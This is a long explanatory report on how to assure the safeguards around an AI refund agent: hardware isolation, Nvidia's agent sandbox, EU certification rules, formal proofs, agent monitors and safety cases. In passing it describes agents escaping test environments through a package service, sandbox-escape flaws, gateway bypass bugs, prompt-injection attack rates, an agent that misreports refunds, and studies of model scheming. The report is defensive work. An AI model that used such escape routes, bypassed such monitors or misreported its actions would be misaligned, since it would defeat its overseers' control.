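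A separation kernel is a very small operating system that divides one computer into compartments and lets data pass between them only along routes fixed in advance. In 2008 the US scheme certified one, Green Hills Software's INTEGRITY-178B, at EAL6 with additions. Such a kernel could keep the agent's code away from the gateway even if both ran on one machine. In 2011 the US authorities withdrew the protection profile for these kernels, explaining that meeting it did not by itself give enough confidence that a larger system built on the kernel would protect national security information. A separation kernel would not be enough to secure the refund agent either, because it would still carry a $5,000 refund along a permitted route.

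A data diode is a network link that carries data in only one direction. In a common design, one end of an optical fibre has a transmitter and no receiver, so nothing can come back, whatever the software does. Evaluators have certified data diodes at EAL7, which is easier because there is so little to examine. The shop can't put one between the gateway and the payments service, because the limiter has to learn whether each refund happened. The shop could use one to copy the log to an archive. A compromised gateway could then send the archive false entries, but it could not read or erase the old ones.

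Cryptographic modules store keys and use them on request. The US and Canadian governments validate them against FIPS 140-3, a standard with four levels. Level 1 requires correct, approved cryptography. Level 2 adds the requirement that tampering leave evidence, Level 3 that the module respond to tampering, for example by erasing its keys, and Level 4 that it be protected against attacks that use extreme temperature or voltage. NIST, the US standards institute, scheduled certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 to be retired in September 2026, so buyers should ask for the newer version.

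A validated module keeps a thief from copying the key, but it doesn't check what the key is used for. It will sign an unapproved refund if a hostile credential broker submits one. And if the payments service requires the secret key itself in each request, the key has to leave the module anyway.

### Nvidia's hardware watchdog

Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform is the most prominent attempt to put agent safeguards into hardware. Nvidia (2026) introduced it on September 28, after several AI companies reported that agents had broken out of test environments. It has a software part, OpenShell, and a hardware part, Sentry.

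According to Nvidia's *OpenShell*, each agent runs in a sandbox, and its network requests pass through a supervisor outside the agent's workload. The supervisor checks each request against a policy, and can allow a read while blocking a write to the same service. It also keeps the real credentials away from the agent. Sentry is a watchdog that runs on a separate processor, the BlueField-4. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) reports that in one of Nvidia's server designs, this processor sits between the agent and its model, and that Sentry can quarantine an agent that tries to cross the software boundary around it.

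Running Sentry on a separate processor is an advantage. An agent that escapes from its sandbox and takes over the host also controls any firewall that runs on that host, but it would still have to break into the BlueField processor to switch off Sentry.

This helps with the refund agent's network limit much more than with its caps. A refund that a faulty gateway has approved looks like ordinary payment traffic. To stop it, Sentry would need to read the decrypted amount and keep its own running total. Even a fast quarantine can let data out. Nvidia's vice president for enterprise AI, Justin Boitano, told reporters that the platform can quarantine a suspicious agent "in milliseconds", according to CBS News' *Nvidia says its new OpenShell platform can stop AI agents*. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* notes that there isn't much detail yet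 about what that means. A quarantine that takes ten milliseconds on a one-gigabit connection lets out 1.25 megabytes, or about 12,500 customer records of 100 bytes each. To protect data like that, Sentry has to block the transfer before it starts. Nvidia also claims to enforce policy in real time, and that claim needs a separate test from the quarantine claim.

Boitano also said that the platform could have stopped July's breach of Hugging Face if AI laboratories had been using it to evaluate models. That is possible, but it depends on the OpenShell policy. One written for the same needs might also have let the agents use the package service through which they got out.

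Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of OpenShell or Sentry against a stated attacker, but some of OpenShell's flaws are public. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026) reported that Nvidia released fixes for 18 vulnerabilities in OpenShell and NemoClaw, a related product, on August 25, a month before the launch. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) describes one that could let an attacker escape the sandbox and rates its severity 9.9 out of 10. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65083* (2026) gives the same score to a flaw in the interface that sets up sandboxes.

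Finding and fixing flaws is part of a vendor's job, and these fixes aren't evidence about Sentry. But they show that code can fall short of a design in which the agent can't influence enforcement. According to Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell*, a release of October 27 prevented the gateway from starting unless the operator had set up authentication, which suggests that earlier versions would start without it. Nvidia tells users of one setup guide that includes OpenShell to run it on a fresh machine with no sensitive credentials and to add their own security measures.

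The two layers may also share a weakness. *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a ServiceNow product can revoke an agent's access across both software and hardware within seconds. This is useful in an emergency, but it means that one outside system can send commands to both layers. An evaluator should find out whether that system could also loosen the layers' restrictions. If it can, an attacker who takes it over doesn't need to defeat OpenShell and Sentry separately.

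### Which parts the EU Cyber Resilience Act covers

European law will soon require some of this checking. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Under the Act as adopted, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since September 11, 2026. The main requirements apply from December 11, 2027.

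Under the Act, manufacturers may assess most products themselves. Two classes of "important" product have stricter rules. Manufacturers may still assess a Class I product themselves if they fully apply recognised standards. A Class II product needs either an assessment involving an outside body or, where a suitable scheme exists, a European cybersecurity certificate at the level "substantial" or higher. A short list of "critical" products faces rules at least as strict as those for Class II.

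If the shop bought every part of the refund agent as a separate product, they would probably fall out as follows.

| Part | Probable category |
|---|---|
| Sandbox, if it is a hypervisor or container runtime | Important, Class II |
| Egress control, if it is a firewall | Important, Class II |
| Identity provider | Important, Class I |
| Operating system | Important, Class I |
| Credential broker | Important, Class I, if it counts as privileged access management |
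| Hardware module that stores keys | Critical, if it counts as a "hardware device with a security box" |
| Tool gateway, policy engine and rate limiter | No category of their own, so self-assessment |
| Harness | Self-assessment |

The parts that enforce the $1,000 cap therefore get the lightest treatment. A gateway inspects and blocks traffic, so a regulator might decide that its core function is a firewall's, which would move it into Class II. A vendor that prefers to assess its own product has a reason to describe it differently.

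The Act has other gaps that matter to the shop. It covers products placed on the market, so it doesn't cover a limiter that the shop writes for its own use. A gateway that a vendor offers purely as an online service is also mostly outside the Act. Makers of free and open-source software in the important classes may assess their own products if they publish the technical documentation. OpenShell has an open-source licence, so Nvidia might be able to use this exception even if OpenShell counts as a container runtime.

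A European certificate may also provide less assurance than its name suggests. Under the EU's Common Criteria scheme, the level "substantial" requires a product to resist only a basic attacker. By the arithmetic above, 100 copies of a capable AI system could shorten a six-month search enough for it to count as a basic attack.

### Whether certified products are safer

To study how certified products fare after evaluation, Janovsky and colleagues at Masaryk University wrote a program that collected 5,356 Common Criteria certificates (1,631 active and 3,725 archived). The program matched the products' names and versions to the US National Vulnerability Database. When the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand, 89 per cent were right.

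The researchers found known vulnerabilities in 362 of the products, or about 7 per cent. That figure is almost certainly too low, because the program could match only 684 products to any entry in the database. Among those 684, the share is 53 per cent, which may be too high because people often create a product's entry to report a flaw in it. Smartcards hardly appear because their makers seldom use this database, so the researchers left them out of the rest of the analysis.

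About 59 per cent of the vulnerabilities became public after the certification date, and the other 41 per cent before it. Some vendors had probably fixed the earlier ones by that date, but the certification documents don't list which fixes a product includes.

More demanding evaluations were associated with somewhat better results. The researchers measured this with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A negative value means that stricter requirements go with fewer or milder flaws.

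| Requirement | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall EAL | −0.02, which could be chance | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Test coverage | −0.03, which could be chance | −0.33 |

The correlation with severity is −0.34, which accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in rank, so Janovsky and colleagues seem generous in calling the relationship strong. The correlation also can't separate the effect of the evaluation from the habits of the companies that volunteer for a strict one. The study has no matched group of uncertified products, so it can't show how much certification improves security. The most common types of flaw in the certified products, such as buffer overflows, were much the same as those in open-source software.

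The most useful result for the shop may be that the vulnerability analysis grade tracks severity slightly better than the overall EAL does. A buyer who can ask only one question about a certificate should ask what level of attacker the product resisted.

The researchers' program also collects FIPS 140 certificates, but they counted vulnerabilities only for Common Criteria. In one of their case studies, a security chip from STMicroelectronics had both a Common Criteria certificate and a FIPS 140-2 certificate when other researchers found that the time it took to sign a message leaked information about its secret key.

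Another case shows how far one flaw can spread. In 2017 researchers announced that a software library in certified Infineon chips generated weak keys, which let attackers work out some private keys from the public ones. The program linked 16 certificates to the flaw directly and found 119 more that referred to those. Estonia used the library in its national identity cards. A notice sent to EU governments that June named other products, and the Estonian government learned of the problem with its cards only in September, shortly before an election with online voting. A shop that buys a certified gateway would likewise need to know which certified parts it contains.

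### The agentgateway review

Smartcards and security chips differ greatly from a refund gateway. Agentgateway, an open-source gateway hosted by the Agentic AI Foundation, provides closer evidence. *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway* (Guan, 2026) examined three places where the gateway's interpretation of a request could differ from what the service behind it received. All three contained flaws, which the developers have since fixed.

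The first flaw was in the code that turns a tool request into an ordinary web request. It let an agent's arguments change parts of the web request that they were not meant to affect. An earlier researcher had found this kind of flaw in agentgateway and three other gateways, although the four projects used different programming languages. An organization that had installed two of them, one behind the other, might have thought it had independent layers of protection, but both would have had the same kind of flaw.

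The second flaw affected long requests. If a request exceeded a size limit, the policy engine received only the beginning, but the gateway forwarded all of it. The third flaw could cause the gateway to apply one route's policy to another route's connection. If the shop had a lenient route for looking up orders and a strict one for refunds, refund requests could have gone through under the lenient rules. The project rated this flaw's severity 8.1 out of 10. It affected only setups that kept sessions open and had several services on different routes.

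A correct rate limiter would not have helped against any of these if the gateway had sent it the wrong amount or bypassed it. An evaluation of only the limiter's code would have missed all three.

Guan's review covers three parts of one product and does not rate how capable an attacker they can resist. But the flaws, fixes and tests are public, so a buyer with a competent engineer can check more of Guan's work than of the work behind a typical certificate. Common Criteria laboratories usually keep their methods and detailed results confidential. The vendor also pays them, which Janovsky and colleagues describe as a conflict of interest.

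### The objection about narrow configurations

Critics of security evaluation often complain that a certificate applies only to one fixed configuration, which few customers use. Janovsky and colleagues describe a version of Windows that was certified at EAL4 on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile, which is rarely true on the internet. In another case, a certified cryptographic library offered both secure and fast functions, but only the secure ones were protected against certain attacks. The maker of a certified smartcard that used the library had probably chosen the fast functions by mistake.

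Agentgateway's settings matter just as much. Since version 1.4.0, a rule that needs to read the whole of an oversized request fails instead of reading part of it. If the shop wrote the rule as "deny requests that contain this", the failed rule doesn't block the request. If it wrote "allow only requests that meet this condition", the gateway refuses the request. The same certified version can therefore block an oversized request at one shop and let it through at another.

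Frequent releases make the problem worse. An evaluation can take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but OpenShell had two releases a week apart, on October 27 and November 3.

These are strong reasons not to certify a whole gateway with every feature switched on, but weaker reasons not to certify its core. The vendor could ask the laboratory to evaluate the limiter for any daily cap between $0 and $100,000, so that a shop could lower its cap from $1,000 to $800 and stay within the certified configuration. Rules that can only refuse requests could stay outside the boundary and change every week, as long as a fault in them can't disturb the core.

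The target of evaluation has to include all the code from where the gateway reads the amount to where it sends the payment, so the vendor can't restrict it to the limiter. If the gateway reserves $62 for the kettle and then sends the payments service a request for $6,200, the cap has failed even though the limiter counted correctly.

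## The case for machine-checked proof

A security evaluator who searches for six months and finds no flaw may still have missed one. Formal verification specialists want assurance that covers every request an agent could send. They keep the trusted core small, write down exactly what it must do, and prove mathematically that the code does it. A program called a proof assistant then checks each step of the proof.

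Machine-checked proof suits a safeguard that faces a persistent AI agent. If engineers have proved that no sequence of requests can break the safeguard's cap, the agent gains nothing by trying ten million sequences.

### Proving the $1,000 cap

The property to prove is that in every reachable state, refunds paid today total at most $1,000. A state is reachable if some sequence of steps leads to it from the start.

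Let P be the amount paid today and Q the amount that the gateway has approved but not yet paid or cancelled. In whole cents, about five billion combinations of P and Q stay within the cap, and for each one the gateway could receive a request for any amount up to $1,000. Testing every case at a million tests a second would take about 16 years.

A proof needs far fewer cases, but P ≤ 1,000 is too weak a statement to start from, because it ignores refunds that the gateway has already approved. Engineers therefore prove a stronger statement about the reserved total, P + Q, called an inductive invariant:

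P ≥ 0, Q ≥ 0 and P + Q ≤ 1,000.

It holds at the start, when both amounts are zero. The remaining work is to show that no step can break it.

| Step | When the gateway may take it | Change | Effect on the invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a refund of x | x > 0 and P + Q + x ≤ 1,000 | Q rises by x | The new sum is the one just checked |
| Refuse | At any time | None | None |
| Pay | The refund is part of Q | x moves from Q to P | The sum stays the same |
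| Cancel | The payment has not happened and never will | Q falls by x | The sum falls |
| Start a new day | Midnight | P returns to zero and Q stays | The sum falls or stays the same |

If the invariant holds before any of these steps, it holds afterwards, so it holds after any number of them. Since Q is never negative, P can't exceed $1,000.

A failed proof can also expose a bug. If a programmer resets both amounts to zero at midnight, a $400 refund approved at 23:59 and paid at 00:01 no longer counts toward the limit, so the gateway can approve another $1,000 and pay out $1,400 that day. The proof fails at the payment step, because subtracting $400 from a Q of zero makes it negative.

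Or suppose the programmer forgets to require that x be positive. With $1,000 already paid, a "refund" of −$500 passes the check and lowers Q to −$500. The gateway then approves a real $500 refund, and the day's payments reach $1,500. A tester might miss both cases, but a proof assistant won't accept the proof until somebody has dealt with them.

The table also treats approval as one indivisible step, like the shared counter's check and addition. If the gateway checks and adds in separate steps, it can approve two simultaneous requests for $600. Four of the six possible orders of the two reads and two additions break the cap. Ten such requests can interleave in more than two quadrillion orders, so tests may miss the bad ones for years. In the proof, the error shows up immediately because the total the gateway read is out of date by the time it adds the second $600, and nothing guarantees that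 the new sum is within the cap.

The proof covers the design, but the code can still be wrong. The proof assumes that numbers can be arbitrarily large, while a common format for whole numbers can't hold anything above 2,147,483,647. If the limiter counts cents in that format and has already approved the $62 kettle, a request for $21,474,836.47 can make the sum wrap to a large negative number, which is below the cap. To rule this out, engineers have to prove the property of the code itself.

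### How far the seL4 proofs reach

The best-known proof of this kind concerns seL4, a microkernel, the small innermost part of an operating system. seL4 can isolate programs that run on the same machine, as an agent's code and a refund limiter would need to be isolated. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) gives its size as about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. Kit, the first kernel whose code was verified directly, had only about 300 lines, written for an imaginary computer.

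The seL4 team first proved functional correctness, meaning the C code does exactly what a formal specification describes. It then proved three security properties, which the seL4 Summit (2026) programme defines. Without authorisation, one program can't modify another's data (integrity), interfere with its access to resources (availability) or learn its information (confidentiality).

A proof about C code doesn't cover the compiler, which turns that code into processor instructions. Heiser (2026) points out that the compiler is hundreds of thousands of lines long, probably contains bugs, and may interpret ambiguous C differently from the proof. The team therefore built a tool that checks the compiled kernel against the C code. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists this result for 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V processors, but many cloud servers use 64-bit Arm. *seL4 security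 proofs now complete on AArch64* announces that the security proofs for that architecture are finished, but a shop using those servers might still have to trust the compiler.

Proof on this scale is expensive. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), which describes an operating system built on seL4, puts the original work at about 12 person-years and $350 a line, or nearly $3 million in total. According to *Context-Free Language Theory Formalization* (2015), the work took about 200,000 lines of proof script, more than 20 for each line of C.

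The seL4 project also found that effort grows with the square of the specification's size. If the refund limiter's specification were a tenth as long as seL4's, verifying it would by that rule take a hundredth of the effort, or about six weeks for one person. That estimate is too rough for a budget, but it shows why verifiers care so much about keeping the core small. Dividing a specification into five equal modules and verifying each separately would cut the work to a fifth, if something enforces the boundaries between them.

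The proofs rest on stated assumptions. The original article, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were correct. The team has since removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* says that faults could remain in the assembly code, boot code and cache-management code, all of which people have reviewed by hand.

Whether the proofs apply also depends on the kernel's configuration. By 2024, seL4's developers had verified 18 of its 32 configurations. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns users that downloading seL4 doesn't give them a verified kernel, and that building on a verified configuration doesn't verify their whole system. They have to know which proofs cover their configuration and set up the rest of the system correctly.

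### What Amazon has proved and what it has tested

Amazon has used formal methods on three components that could help limit what an agent can do, and all three rely on testing or unproved assumptions as well as proof.

| Component | What Amazon's engineers proved | What they tested or left outside |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar, a language for authorisation rules | Properties of a mathematical model of the language | The production engine, which they test against the model |
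| Firecracker, a small virtual machine monitor | Selected properties of parts of the code, including its rate limiter | Most of the monitor and the operating system beneath it |
| Nitro Isolation Engine, which separates customers' virtual machines | That the engine's code keeps the machines apart | The processor, the firmware and the rest of the cloud platform |

Cedar would suit the refund agent's policy engine. Its developers modeled the language in Lean, a proof assistant, and proved that the model refuses any request that no rule permits and that a rule forbidding a request always overrides one permitting it. The proofs cover only the model, while customers run a faster engine written in Rust. To check that the two agree, the developers feed both the same random inputs by the million and look for differences. They reported in 2024 that writing the proofs had exposed four bugs and testing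 had exposed 21 more.

Nor do those proofs cover the daily cap, because Cedar keeps no running total and the gateway has to supply one.

Firecracker creates the lightweight virtual machines in which AWS runs customers' code, and it could serve as an agent's sandbox. Its engineers use Kani, a tool that checks a property for every input within set bounds. They used it to check the token bucket that limits each machine's network and disk traffic, and found a rounding error that let a machine exceed its limit by up to 0.01 per cent in some cases. The excess is trivial, but ordinary tests would probably have missed the error.

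AWS announced the Nitro Isolation Engine in December 2025. Its engineers moved the code that separates virtual machines into a small component and proved properties of that component, rather than the whole hypervisor, with Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant used for seL4. This is the closest commercial example of what formal verifiers recommend. But it protects one customer's virtual machine from another's, so it can't enforce the refund cap.

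### Monitors built for agents

Three 2026 papers offer formal guarantees for AI agents. None reports a machine-checked proof.

Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, put the monitor at the edge of a virtual machine that contains the whole agent. Tool calls and scripts that the agent writes all reach the monitor as file operations or network requests, so the agent can't avoid it by using an unexpected tool. The design has three guarantees:

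- Every effect that leaves the machine passes the monitor.
- No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
- Nobody outside ever observes an effect that the monitor refused.

These hold even if the agent is fully hostile, but they assume that the monitored channels are the only ones, that the model's supplier does not help the attacker, and that the host and monitor work correctly. Hempel and colleagues also set aside escapes from the virtual machine. They say the monitor is tamper-proof and small "by the assumptions", but the prototype relies on a hypervisor, a web proxy, a layered file system and the host's operating system. A verifier would have to prove those parts correct or remove them.

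The guarantees don't cover the choice of which effects the monitor should release. A written policy decides most cases and a language model decides the rest, so Hempel and colleagues measured how well the defence worked. On the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks succeeded in 2.7 per cent of cases, down from 47.0 per cent without a defence. On another benchmark, attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded in 8.8 per cent of cases. Both benchmarks simulate their tools in memory and have no machine boundary, so the researchers connected the monitor through an adapter. The results are therefore evidence about the policy and the language model, but provide very little evidence about whether the boundary holds.

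*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents PunkGo, a system that comes closer to the refund cap. It gives each agent a budget of "energy", an accounting unit, and aims to keep it from falling below zero. PunkGo reserves the energy an action needs before recording the action, and only one component may commit actions, so two requests can't use the same energy. In a test with a budget of 100 and each action using 15, six actions succeeded and PunkGo refused the seventh, with 10 left.

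Zhang supports this and four other invariants with proof sketches and leaves machine checking to future work, although the paper elsewhere calls PunkGo a "verified kernel". Zhang's first assumption is that the kernel's code correctly implements the protocol, which is what verification would have to show. Zhang also assumes reliable hardware and a sound cryptographic hash function, and excludes attackers with full control of the host.

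As it stands, PunkGo would not enforce the shop's cap. The agent carries out commands itself and then reports what it did. The agent could refund $5,000 and report $50, and PunkGo would preserve the false report. The invariant would limit money only if the component that keeps the budget also controlled the payments key.

*When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) extends the problem of simultaneous requests to everything an agent relied on when it made a decision. Suppose a manager approves a large refund, then withdraws the approval while the model is still composing its request. The database may still accept the refund because its own records are consistent. He and Yu's gate locks the records that the decision depends on before reading and checking them, and holds the locks until the change is permanently stored. Outside services must also guarantee that their answers will stay valid until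 then.

Their theorem shows that, under seven assumptions, each committed action fits into a single order of events in which everything the agent relied on was still true. Trusted software must record every input the model receives. Every program that changes the data must take the same locks. The rules and their registry must be correct, outside services must meet their guarantees, and a component that fails must stop instead of giving wrong answers. If the recorder misses an input that matters, the theorem no longer applies, and the gate might not fail closed.

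He and Yu prove the theorem in prose, and their paper contains the kind of error a proof assistant would catch. In one example, an agent orders 60 units when existing commitments have risen to 45 and the cap has fallen to 80. They first explain that the gate must refuse the order because 105 is more than 80. In their test results, however, they count approval as correct on the ground that 60 + 45 ≤ 80. Either the prototype approved an order it should have refused or the paper misreports the test. The error undermines the claim that the prototype prevented every anomaly in its 28 test scenarios, though it doesn't refute the theorem.

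### Where proofs stop

A proof can be valid even if the rule it verifies is wrong. If somebody types $10,000 instead of $1,000 in the rule, the same invariant holds with the larger number. Formal tools can help people examine a policy, for instance by searching for any request above $500 that the rules would allow, but someone has to think of what to search for.

No gateway can fully enforce some rules. He and Yu prove that if a valid action and an invalid one look identical to the gateway, it can't approve the valid one and still avoid every error. An honest complaint about a cracked kettle may look exactly like a dishonest one, so the shop has to find more evidence or accept some mistakes.

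A route around the proved component is equally dangerous. Devices such as network cards can often write directly to memory, bypassing the processor's usual checks. Special hardware can restrict them, but seL4's *Verified Configurations* says that none of the verified configurations accounts for this hardware. The package service through which OpenAI's agents reached the internet was the same kind of route, at the scale of a whole deployment.

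Hardware faults make the machine do something other than what its code specifies, so the shop still needs error-correcting memory or a second copy of the stored total.

Timing can leak secrets even when no program reads another's data. If the agent's code shares a processor with the credential broker, the agent might learn something about the payments key by timing its own operations. According to Trustworthy Systems, seL4's confidentiality proof covers leaks through the kernel's storage but not through timing. Sison (2026) reports that an earlier study found some timing leaks impossible to close on the x86 and Arm processors it examined, because those processors had no way to clear or disable certain internal state. Researchers are now adding protection against timing leaks to the seL4 proofs. Until that protection works on ordinary servers, it is safer to keep the key on a different machine.

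People who verify systems accept these limits, but reply that proof removes whole classes of flaws from the part it covers. seL4's proofs imply that the verified code has no buffer overflows, memory leaks or arithmetic exceptions. Buffer overflows were among the most common flaws that Janovsky and colleagues found in certified products, so similar proofs would improve many of those products.

They also reply that a proof requires people to list their assumptions, which shows reviewers where to look. A recent bug in the seL4 kernel supports both sides. The release notes for version 16.0.0 describe an error in cache handling on 32-bit Arm that could crash the kernel, even in verified configurations. The proofs relied on the assumption that this code was correct, and manual review had evidently missed the error. But the developers had publicly listed that part of the code as unproved. According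 to the same notes, new proofs uncovered a number of the other problems fixed in that release.

The argument for machine-checked proof is stronger than the argument against it for the refund cap. The rule can be stated in one line, the core that enforces it is small, and an agent may test it repeatedly. The case is much weaker for a gateway with hundreds of features, or for a limit that nobody can state precisely.

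### How certifiers credit a proof

Aviation already has rules for accepting proofs as evidence. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the aircraft software standard DO-178C, lets engineers use formal analysis in place of some reviews and tests. Airbus had replaced some unit tests of A380 software with proofs before the supplement existed.

DO-333 requires the notation to have a precise mathematical meaning, and the method must never report that a property holds when it might not. Engineers have to state and justify every assumption. If they prove a property of the source code and want credit for the compiled program, they must show that compilation preserves that property. They also need evidence that their tools are reliable, unless someone checks the tools' output another way.

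Some testing is still required, because only tests on the real computer can show that the software and hardware work together. When proofs replace tests, engineers also have to show that the requirements are complete and that the code does nothing unintended. For the refund gateway, they would have to show, among other things, that no leftover maintenance function can issue a payment without the check.

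The top Common Criteria levels also require formal evidence. EAL6 requires a formal model of the product's security policy. EAL7 adds a formal specification of its security functions and a formal description of the high-level design, with proofs that these agree. Neither level requires a proof that extends to the code, so the seL4 proofs go further than EAL7 on that point.

A vendor with such a proof of its refund limiter still wouldn't automatically qualify for EAL7, because the laboratory would also do its own testing. The laboratory's testers could start with the proof's list of assumptions.

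## The case for judging the whole deployment with a safety case

A proof, a security certificate and a SIL each come with conditions that the shop must meet, such as keeping the gateway's clock right. Advocates of safety cases start with these conditions. They argue that safety depends on the whole system and its setting, so nobody can establish it by collecting certificates for the parts.

Suppose the shop buys a certified gateway for its refund agent. A year later it buys another for a second agent, which compensates customers for late parcels. Each gateway limits its agent to $1,000 a day, so the shop can now lose $2,000 a day. Both certificates are correct, and the vendor had no way of knowing about the second agent.

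The gap is one of logic. Let A₁ be the conditions under which the gateway vendor makes its claim, and G₁ the claim itself. The gateway's certificate supports

A₁ ⇒ G₁,

and the sandbox's certificate supports A₂ ⇒ G₂. To conclude that the deployment meets its limit T, the shop must also show that A₁ and A₂ are true on its own premises, and that

(G₁ and G₂) ⇒ T.

Neither certificate covers those two steps. The conditions can even be circular. The gateway vendor may assume that the sandbox keeps the agent away from the gateway's settings, while the sandbox vendor assumes that the gateway never passes on a command to reconfigure the sandbox. This circular reasoning can be sound if each part needs the other to have worked only up to the moment before, as in a proof by induction. Someone else has to make that argument because neither vendor is in a position to.

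### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. It begins with a claim that could be shown to be false, such as "the agent never pays out more than $1,000 in a calendar day." "The agent is safe" is too vague to refute. The context defines what the claim covers, such as which version of the gateway, which currency and which time zone.

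Evidence means records and results, and the argument explains why they support the claim. People often skip the argument. A report of 10,000 refused refunds supports the claim about the daily cap only if there is reason to think those requests resemble what a hostile model would send. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) find that a published safety case for an AI system gives no argument linking its evidence to its claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. Many engineers draw their cases in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that uses different shapes for claims, arguments and evidence, which makes a missing argument easier to see.

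A good case also records doubts. Some contradict the claim itself, such as a bank statement that shows $1,240 in refunds on one day. Others concern the evidence. The testers might have used a dummy payments service that never loses a reply, for example. There can also be doubt about whether sound evidence supports the claim, as when the tests covered only one of the shop's four gateways.

### A short case for the refund agent

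The shop's case might begin, "Even if the refund agent's model turns hostile, the agent will not pay out more than $1,000 a day, make more than ten refunds in any hour, or connect to anything but the payments service. The shop can bear the harm still possible within those limits." The context is one version of the gateway, one payments account in US dollars, and a day that ends at midnight in New York.

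| Supporting claim | Evidence | What certificates add | Doubt on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every refund goes through the gateway | List of everyone and everything that holds a payments key; daily comparison of the payments company's statement with the gateway's records | Nothing | A former contractor may still have a key |
| The gateway never approves refunds beyond the caps | Proof or evaluation report for the limiter; the shop's own attempt to reach $1,001 | Most of the support | The installed version may differ from the certified one |
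| The vendor's conditions hold in this shop | Clock alarm; trial restore of the counter from a backup; test with a lost reply | The list of conditions to check | Nobody has tried a restore during a busy hour |
| The agent can't contact other addresses | Firewall rules; connection attempts from the sandbox and the harness | Support for the sandbox and firewall products | The payments service might relay traffic |
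| The shop can bear losses within the caps | The owner's signed decision; schedule of checks for false claims | Nothing | Staff check only on Mondays |
| Refusals don't leave customers stranded | Record of how soon staff deal with refused requests | Nothing | Nobody covers public holidays |

The fifth row shows what the shop gains from the exercise. If staff look for false claims every Monday at 10:00, a fraud that begins just after one check can run until the next. That week includes parts of eight calendar days, so the fraud can cost $8,000 even if every safeguard works perfectly. A daily check would reduce the maximum loss to $2,000. If such a fraud happened once in ten years, the daily check would save the shop an average of $600 a year, more than the roughly $485 it would save by raising its limiter from SIL 1 to SIL 3.

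All six supporting claims have to be true. If the shop is 95 per cent confident in each, and the doubts are independent, its confidence in the whole case is 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent. A proof that raises the second claim to 99.9 per cent would bring that to just 77 per cent. If the shop is only 60 per cent sure that it has found every payments key, no certificate can raise its confidence in the whole case above 60 per cent. Few people can put reliable numbers on claims like these, but even rough estimates are enough to show that the shop should look for the contractor's key before it pays for a proof.

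### Autonomous vehicles and nuclear plants

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for vehicles that drive themselves without human supervision. Underwriters Laboratories, a US safety organisation, first published it in 2020. The manufacturer writes a safety case, and the standard lists many topics the case has to address, along with typical mistakes. A manufacturer that thinks a topic doesn't apply has to explain why. The standard doesn't specify which sensors to fit or how many miles to test. The manufacturer can cite conformity with a component standard such as ISO 26262 as evidence, just as the shop cites the gateway's certificate. Independent assessors then check the case.

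The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken on the road that could show a claim to be false. If the case relies on the vehicle leaving cyclists a certain gap, every closer pass counts against it, even if nobody gets hurt. The shop's daily comparison of statements serves the same purpose. One $40 payment with no matching gateway record refutes the first claim in the table, even if the day's total was far below $1,000. However, UL 4600 doesn't set an acceptable level of overall risk, so a manufacturer has to choose one and defend it.

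The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. The standard conditions of a nuclear site licence require the operator to justify safety in every phase from design to decommissioning. The operator must also derive the plant's operating limits from the safety case and review the case periodically, usually every ten years. The Office for Nuclear Regulation assesses cases and can withhold permission for the next step.

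The refund shop worked in the opposite direction, first picking a $1,000 limit and then looking for components that could enforce it. A nuclear inspector would ask how the shop chose that limit.

### What Feakins, Habli and Morgan find missing

AI companies and governments have quickly adopted the term. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute set out a research agenda on them in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), one of the founding papers, argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Its definition of a developer excludes companies that build products on somebody else's model, such as the refund shop.

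Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that this literature uses the term "safety case" but leaves out most of the method. The founding papers justify safety cases by their use in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Those industries gained that experience by following particular practices, so a developer that drops the practices can't cite the experience as support.

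The main practice missing from safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, is starting early. Most of these cases defend a decision to release a model that is already built, largely by showing that tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers do test their engines against bird strikes, but their argument that an engine is safe rests mainly on decisions they made throughout its design. Keeping the payments key out of the refund agent's sandbox is such a decision, and it supports the safety case far more strongly than a launch-day test in which the agent happened not to look for a key.

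Safety cases for frontier AI also define hazards loosely. One founding paper covers only catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask when a badly specified goal becomes a hazard under such a definition, and who decides. In older industries, a named person also accepts the remaining risk. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that a training method could cut scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own aims) from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. A safety engineer would want to know who accepted the risk that remained, and why.

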